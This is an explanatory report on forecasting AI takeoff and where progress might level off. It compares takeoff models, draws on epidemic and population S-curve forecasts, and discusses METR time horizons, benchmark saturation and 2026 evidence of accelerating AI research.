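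They also affect the length of takeoff. A reader noticed that a small change to the trend in coding ability lengthened the time from automated coder to superintelligence from 2.7 years to more than 4, though it should have affected only the first stage. A developer suspected that the later start caused this, because computing power grows more slowly by then. He tested this by delaying the automated coder to about the beginning of 2040 in two different ways, and superintelligence followed 4 years and 2 months later in both cases. He added that a slower rise in coding automation might also contribute, though he expected computing power to matter more.

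Daniel Kokotajlo, who also developed the model, is not convinced that a later takeoff would be slower. By then companies would have huge numbers of chips, and the first systems to automate research would probably use them inefficiently, leaving a lot of room for rapid improvement.

### The odds of a fast takeoff

With Lifland's inputs, the AI Futures Project finds a 26% chance that superintelligence arrives within one year of the automated coder and a 43% chance within three. His own estimates are higher.

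| Time from automated coder to superintelligence | Model | Lifland's own view |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 year | 26% | 30% |
| 1 to 3 years | 17% | 30% |
| More than 3 years | 57% | 40% |

His adjustment mostly makes takeoffs of one to three years more likely. The model leaves out AI's effect on chip design, chip production and the wider economy, which would take a while to matter but could restart an intelligence explosion that had stalled. He also thinks companies with abundant AI labour would move towards research that needs fewer experiments. The possibility of unknown mistakes in the model makes him expect a slower takeoff, but he gives the other considerations more weight. His median is about two years and Kokotajlo's is about one and a half, compared with about five years in the model's median run.

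These probabilities are not directly comparable with Davidson and Houlden's, because the group times takeoff from the automated coder, when people still direct the research. In January 2026 the group corrected its comparison with the *AI 2027* model, and the correction made the new model's takeoff slightly slower. The corrected comparison gives a 38% chance of a takeoff at least as fast as the older model's median.

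In a published sensitivity analysis, the time to superintelligence depends most on how quickly AI's research taste improves as effective compute grows. Several other inputs can lengthen this time to more than six and a half years, including how much having fewer chips for experiments slows research and how good the automated coder's taste is, but the ultimate limit on taste is not one of them. Kokotajlo trusts the model's takeoff forecasts less than its date for the automated coder, and he thinks disputes about how to model takeoff currently matter more than evidence about particular inputs.

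### Which limits can move a date

| Model | What is limited | Where | Effect on reported dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors | Spending on one training run | Growth slows to 3% a year at about $200 billion | Delays the forecast |
| Biological anchors | Hardware prices and algorithms | Logistic ceilings | Can delay or prevent the milestone |
| Full Takeoff Model | Share of chips in one training run | About 10% within a few years | Lengthens takeoff |
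| Full Takeoff Model | Spending on one training run | 1% of world GDP | Rarely any |
| Full Takeoff Model | Tasks automated | 100% | None, affects only what follows |
| *GATE* | Software efficiency | 10,000 times its 2025 level | Delays full automation by months |
| *GATE* | Hardware efficiency | 100,000 times its 2025 level | Slight delay |
| *GATE* | Total computing power | 2 × 10^38 FLOP a year | None, affects only what follows |
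| *GATE* | Tasks automated | 100% | None, affects only what follows |
| AI Futures Model | Research taste | Limits of intelligence | Usually a small delay to superintelligence |
| AI Futures Model | Growth of chips and staff | No fixed cap, but an assumed slowdown | Delays the automated coder and lengthens takeoff |

Most of the limits that change a milestone's date by a year or more are limits on money and chips. They slow growth before AI reaches the milestone, whereas the limits on heat and intelligence are usually too far above it to affect the date. GATE's software ceiling affects the date of full automation mainly because of the shape of the curve approaching the ceiling. With a logistic curve and the same ceiling, software would gain 2.7 orders of magnitude in the nine years to 2034, almost exactly as much as with no ceiling.

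## Whether data can show where progress will flatten

Forecasters could in principle estimate the ceiling on AI progress from enough measurements instead of assuming one, but this is hard to do long before progress levels off. If progress slows only near the ceiling, earlier measurements look almost the same however high the ceiling is. A more gradual slowdown shows up sooner, but it is easy to attribute to the wrong cause.

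### Two years of perfect data

Suppose A starts at 1 and initially grows tenfold a year, and an observer measures it without error for two years.

| Curve | Ceiling | A after two years |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 10^4 | 99 |
| Logistic | 10^8 | 100 |
| Gompertz | 10^11 | 67 |
| Gompertz | 10^16 | 76 |

The two logistic ceilings differ by a factor of 10,000, but the levels differ by only 1%. If measurements are accurate to within 20%, the observer won't notice the lower ceiling until about 3.4 years in, when A is at 2,000 and can only grow another fivefold. With a hard stop, the data contain no information about the ceiling until growth ends.

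The Gompertz levels differ by about 12%, but an observer can use this difference only if they already trust the Gompertz form and know the initial growth rate almost exactly, and nobody knows the real rate nearly that well. If growth actually started at 10.7-fold a year, the curve with the lower ceiling also reaches 76 after two years, and the two curves never differ by more than 4% over those two years.

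### Forecasting the end of an epidemic

Epidemiologists have a similar problem, because the total number of cases in an outbreak usually follows an S-curve and they want to know its ceiling early. Unlike AI forecasters, they find out within months whether their estimates were right.

*Real-time Forecast of Multiphase Outbreak* fitted Richards curves to the 2003 SARS outbreak in the Toronto area. The second wave passed its turning point on 24 May, after which new cases became less frequent. The estimates of its final size changed as follows.

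| Data up to | Estimated final cases | Range | Exponent for how suddenly growth slows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 May | 223 | 200–247 | 3.9 |
| 29 May | 271 | 241–302 | 1.6 |
| 2 June | 250 | 246–253 | 2.4 |
| 6 June | 249 | 247–250 | 2.6 |

The first range just misses the final estimate, even though it uses data from after the turning point. The estimated exponent, which corresponds to v in the Richards family, also more than halved within four days, so the data showed the shape of the slowdown no better than its end point. According to the same paper, forecasters could have detected the outbreak's turning points only five to ten days after they happened. One of these was the start of the second wave, which anyone who took the apparent plateau before it for the ceiling would have missed.

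A study of Zika in Brazil, *Simple framework for real-time forecast in a data-limited situation*, found that estimates of the epidemic's final size became stable once the data extended slightly past the turning point. Before then, outside knowledge could help. Zika depends on mosquitoes, which become scarce from May each year, so the turning point probably had to come before May.

Early forecasts sometimes succeed. *Mathematical appraisal of SARS-CoV-2 Omicron epidemic outbreak in unprecedented Shanghai lockdown* reports a correct forecast of the turning point in Shanghai, though the forecast was completed only three days in advance.

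Chance also limits how precise a forecast can be. In the models of *Limits to Forecasting Precision for Outbreaks of Directly Transmitted Diseases*, the standard deviation of an outbreak's final size often exceeds the average size, even when the forecaster knows every parameter. Drake (2005), in *Fundamental Limits to the Precision of Early Warning Systems for Epidemics*, cites meningitis, where seasonal winds help predict when an epidemic will come but not how large it will be. For AI, the comparable source of chance would be a rare discovery that makes much further progress possible.

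### Forecasts of levelling off in other fields

Even data from well past the turning point can give the wrong ceiling if conditions change. In 1920 the biologists Raymond Pearl and Lowell Reed fitted a logistic curve to US census figures and estimated a ceiling of 197 million people. Their curve had its turning point in 1914 and stayed within 5% of every census up to 1950. But birth rates rose after the Second World War, and the population passed the estimated ceiling in the late 1960s. The 2020 census counted 331 million people, while the curve gives about 190 million for that year.

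In 1960, von Foerster and his colleagues fitted a curve to world population that reaches infinity at a finite date. It failed in the opposite direction, by missing a slowdown. The growth rate peaked within the decade and has mostly fallen since, though nothing in two thousand years of data had indicated that it would.

In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert forecast that US oil production would peak between 1965 and 1970, and it peaked in 1970. He took his ceiling from geologists' estimates of how much oil the ground contained, not from the production curve. Production then declined for decades, but hydraulic fracturing made new deposits profitable, and in 2018 output passed the 1970 record.

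Some technologies have levelled off. Jet airliners fly at about the same speed today as in the late 1950s, mainly because flying faster uses too much fuel. The clock speed of processors rose from about 5 million cycles a second in 1978 to almost 4 billion in 2004, and has not doubled since, because faster chips overheat. But total computing power kept growing because manufacturers put more processing units on each chip, so someone who tracked only clock speed would have seen a plateau and missed the new source of growth.

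These famous cases aren't a representative sample, so they don't show how often such forecasts succeed, but they suggest that it helps to know what causes the limit. Hubbert had estimates of the oil in the ground. The equivalent for AI software is the comparison with human learning, which only places the ceiling within a range of 10 orders of magnitude.

### Measures that flatten by themselves

A measurement may level off because of how it is scaled, even if the technology is still improving steadily. Suppose an AI system's success rate on a task rises from 90% to 99% and then to 99.9%. The first improvement adds 9 percentage points and the second only 0.9, so the score seems to be levelling off. But the average number of attempts per failure goes from 10 to 100 to 1,000, which is steady exponential growth.

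AI models already score at or near 100% on several benchmarks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement gives scores of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, 99.9% on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on the cybersecurity test ExploitBench. These scores will now stay flat however much AI improves. Yet Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that Astra scored only 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the benchmark's neutral software instead of a setup that used OpenAI's own features. With the neutral software, the score could still rise by 37 points, so the room left for improvement on a benchmark can depend on how the model is run.

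According to the blogger thezvi in *AI #197*, OpenAI has proposed perplexity as a newer measure of progress and published the perplexity of its base models over time. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token in a text. It falls as models improve, but it can't fall below a level set by the unpredictability of the text itself, and that level is unknown. The curve must eventually flatten, and it could do so while other abilities keep growing.

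In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) makes the broader objection that AI has no scale on which each step represents the same gain in capability, as each degree Celsius represents the same change in temperature. Without such a scale, one cannot tell whether progress is exponential or reaching a limit. Benchmarks can show that one system is better than another, but not how much better. The objection matters less for software efficiency, which has natural units such as the computation needed for a fixed result, but it applies fully once a forecaster translates efficiency into ability.

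### What METR's time horizon can measure

METR's time horizon avoids the cap at 100% because it measures task length, which has no upper limit in principle. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the task length, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which an AI agent is expected to succeed with a given reliability. An agent with a 50% horizon of two hours is expected to succeed on half of all two-hour tasks.

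But making a task ten times longer for people may not always make it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. They used which systems solved each task to estimate its difficulty for AI, then compared that with how long the task takes people. Difficulty rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rose. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

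The choice of tasks can produce an apparent takeoff or plateau even when AI ability rises at a steady pace. Suppose ability rises by one unit a year, and tasks that take ten times as long are usually one unit harder. The horizon then grows tenfold a year. Over a range where such tasks are only half a unit harder, it would grow a hundredfold a year. Over a range where they are two units harder, it would grow only about threefold a year.

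Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential trend so far. They estimated ability without converting it to human time, and their rescaled estimates almost exactly matched METR's series. But the tasks they analysed took at most about 30 hours, and they see no reason to assume that the same relationship holds for longer ones.

A shortage of long tasks now also limits what the data can show. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says most of the tasks behind the original horizons took people 8 hours or less. Once AI completes nearly all the tasks in a suite, METR cannot tell a somewhat better system from a much better one. Replacing the tasks is expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost over a million dollars.

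METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues), in November 2026. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update adds much longer tasks, with estimates of how long people would take to do them. If every estimate is double the true time, the horizon is also double what it should be, which is a small error in a series that doubles several times a year. An error that grows with task length would be a bigger problem, because it could hide a real slowdown or create a false one.

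### An S-curve fitted to the horizons

The original METR paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted a logistic curve to METR's results for 15 leading models and put its turning point at 6 June 2025, eight months before they published. METR had earlier fitted a similar curve whose turning point was far in the future.

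The results can differ so much partly because the two methods weigh errors differently. METR fits its exponential trend to the logarithm of the horizon, so a 10% error counts equally for every model. Ge and colleagues fitted their logistic curve to the horizon in minutes, so the longest horizons count most. A 10% error in GPT-5's 137 minutes adds more than ten times as much to their total error as a 100% error in GPT-4's 4 minutes. Their fit therefore depends mostly on the last year or so of data. They acknowledge that comparing the two methods' errors is not fair, and that data alone cannot rule out either kind of growth.

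Growth along a logistic curve starts to slow at half the curve's ceiling. The discussion under tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, gives time horizons of 92 minutes for o3, released in April 2025, and 137 minutes for GPT-5, released that August. If growth started to slow between those two points, the ceiling would be roughly three to four and a half hours. But *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) lists about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released the month the paper appeared. METR had changed its tasks in the meantime, but that is unlikely to explain all of the difference.

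Ge and colleagues also propose a model that calculates ability by multiplying two S-curves, one for the base model and one for "reasoning", the training that teaches models to work through problems step by step. Growth starts to slow in November 2024 on the first curve and in June 2026 on the second. Their forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then levels off, unless a new breakthrough starts another curve.

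They also analyse a product of several S-curves with evenly spaced turning points. With four S-curves, the growth rate falls in steps from 4 to 3, 2, 1 and 0 as each one levels off. This could produce the gradual slowdown that a Gompertz curve assumes, but only if no new S-curves replace the old ones.

No levelling off had appeared by November 2026. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report that GPT-6 Astra's horizon is about one working week and that horizons double every 3.6 months. Doubling every seven months from GPT-5's level would have given a horizon of only about 8 hours when OpenAI released Astra in September, so even the original exponential trend was too slow.

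People have also read too much into single results. In August 2025 a LessWrong commenter took GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes as strong evidence against the faster-than-exponential growth in *AI 2027*, which put the horizon at 4 hours by the end of that year. The commenter was right that the horizon would not reach 4 hours in 2025, but METR's series reached it in early 2026.

### The series in late 2026

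Most of the series are still rising, but they do not agree on the pace.

| Measure | Recent result |
|---|---|
| METR's 50% horizon | About a working week, doubling every 3.6 months |
| 50% horizon without written reasoning | About 3 minutes, doubling every year |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | About 14 points a year since September 2024 |
| Anthropic's internal capability index | About 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before |
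| OpenAI's research tasks of 2 to 4 hours | Success up from 23% to 46% between March and October 2026 |

The second row comes from *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which tested models that had to answer without first writing out their reasoning. The gap between the first two rows suggests that much of the recent growth depends on letting models work longer before they answer.

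Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. These fields suit reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards successful attempts, because computers can check the answers automatically. Epoch AI warns that the acceleration may not extend to other work, and METR's new tests give this warning some support. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that AI systems did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

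METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) makes the strongest claim of acceleration. According to thezvi's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimates that progress at Anthropic is about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably accounts for most of the increase. METR saw no bottleneck or sharply diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including the analysis of bottlenecks.

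More than one trend fits the published data points. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart with other trend lines. A single jump with Anthropic's Mythos models, followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before, also fits the data quite well. That would still be an acceleration, but extending it gives slower future progress than extending METR's line.

Much of the acceleration also appears to come from faster growth in spending and other inputs, according to an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano that Naam cites in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Inputs are growing fast. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* update reports that its median researcher used AI worth $2,400 a day at list prices in October, 62% more than in September. If progress accelerates because a company spends more, the returns to each unit of research may still be falling.

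In OpenAI's task data, the comparison between shorter and longer tasks also depends on the measure. Success rose by 23 percentage points on tasks of two to four hours and by 22 points, from 13% to 35%, on tasks of four to eight hours. Those gains are almost equal in points, but success doubled on the shorter tasks and rose 2.7-fold on the longer ones.

### Why forecasters expect slowing or acceleration

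Daniel Kokotajlo now expects an intelligence explosion in 2027, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Ajeya Cotra thinks some of the evidence, taken at face value, implies extreme superintelligence within a year. Both rely on the feedback loop, reasoning that if AI has already doubled the pace of research and nothing has yet limited the effect, better systems should speed research up further. Cotra has also called for far more and better evidence, and one sceptic said METR's report "is missing too much".

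Naam accepts that AI is improving quickly, but argues that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what it can do in real research. In data from inside the companies, AI succeeds 80% of the time only on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after he adjusts OpenAI's figure for flawed tasks. Horizons extrapolated from the Epoch index are 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. Part of the gap arises because METR times generally skilled programmers, while a specialist may need only a tenth as long. Accounting for that would still leave the extrapolated horizons three to four times as long as the real-world ones. Naam also finds that OpenAI's real-world horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

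*METR time horizons now 10x year* predicted that growth in horizons would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of computing budgets. A company that raises that share from 1% to 50% gets a fiftyfold increase in computing for reinforcement learning without buying any chips, but it can only do so once. A doubling time of 3.6 months is still tenfold growth a year, the pace the post described, so the slowdown had not appeared by November 2026, though it could still come in 2027.

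These forecasts all concern the pace of progress over the next year or two, and none of the evidence for them measures the distance to a ceiling. Faster growth is some evidence against a strong gradual slowdown already under way, though growing budgets could hide one. Faster growth is also compatible with any logistic ceiling or hard stop more than about an order of magnitude above today's level. If progress follows one of those curves, an explosion that ends after 6 orders of magnitude would look the same today as one that ends after 16.

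### Telling a near ceiling from a limit on speed

If progress slows, an AI company could learn more about the cause by tracking how much each new system improves on the last, how long each one takes to develop, and what happens when researchers get more chips for experiments. The cause can't be identified from the overall pace of progress.

| Cause | Gain from each generation | Time per generation | Effect of more chips for experiments |
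|---|---|---|---|
| Near ceiling on software | Shrinks | Need not change | Little |
| Shortage of experiments | Shrinks, unless researchers wait longer | Lengthens if they wait | Progress speeds up |
| Minimum generation time | Can stay the same | Stops falling | Little, unless chips shorten the slowest step |

The most useful sign is how much more researchers discover when they get more chips. A research group that can run twice as many experiments should find little more than before if software is close to its ceiling, but considerably more if experiments are the bottleneck. A company could test this by doubling the experiment budget of some groups while keeping the number of researchers and AI agents the same. It would have to measure software efficiency at a fixed scale of training, because more chips also allow larger training runs, which improve AI even if the software stays the same.

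Ideas get harder to find even when there is no ceiling, so smaller gains from the same research effort do not establish that one exists. Without a ceiling, if research input is constant and β is 0.25, each doubling of software lowers its growth rate by the same 16%. With a logistic ceiling, the growth rate falls by 28% as software goes from an eighth to a quarter of the ceiling, and by 44% as it goes from a quarter to a half. Drops that get bigger with each doubling would therefore suggest a ceiling. On a logistic curve, this pattern becomes clear only in the last few doublings, and a shortage of experiments can produce something similar, so the test with extra chips is still necessary.

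Outsiders cannot run that test, and they lack most of the data they would need to judge the results. Genewein and colleagues recommend quantitatively tracking both the automation of AI research and the frictions that might slow it, which they consider a modest measure that could greatly improve forecasts. OpenAI has begun to publish success rates and spending for its research agents. Forecasters trying to locate a ceiling would benefit most from also knowing how much each generation improved on the last and how long it took to develop, including systems that the companies never release.
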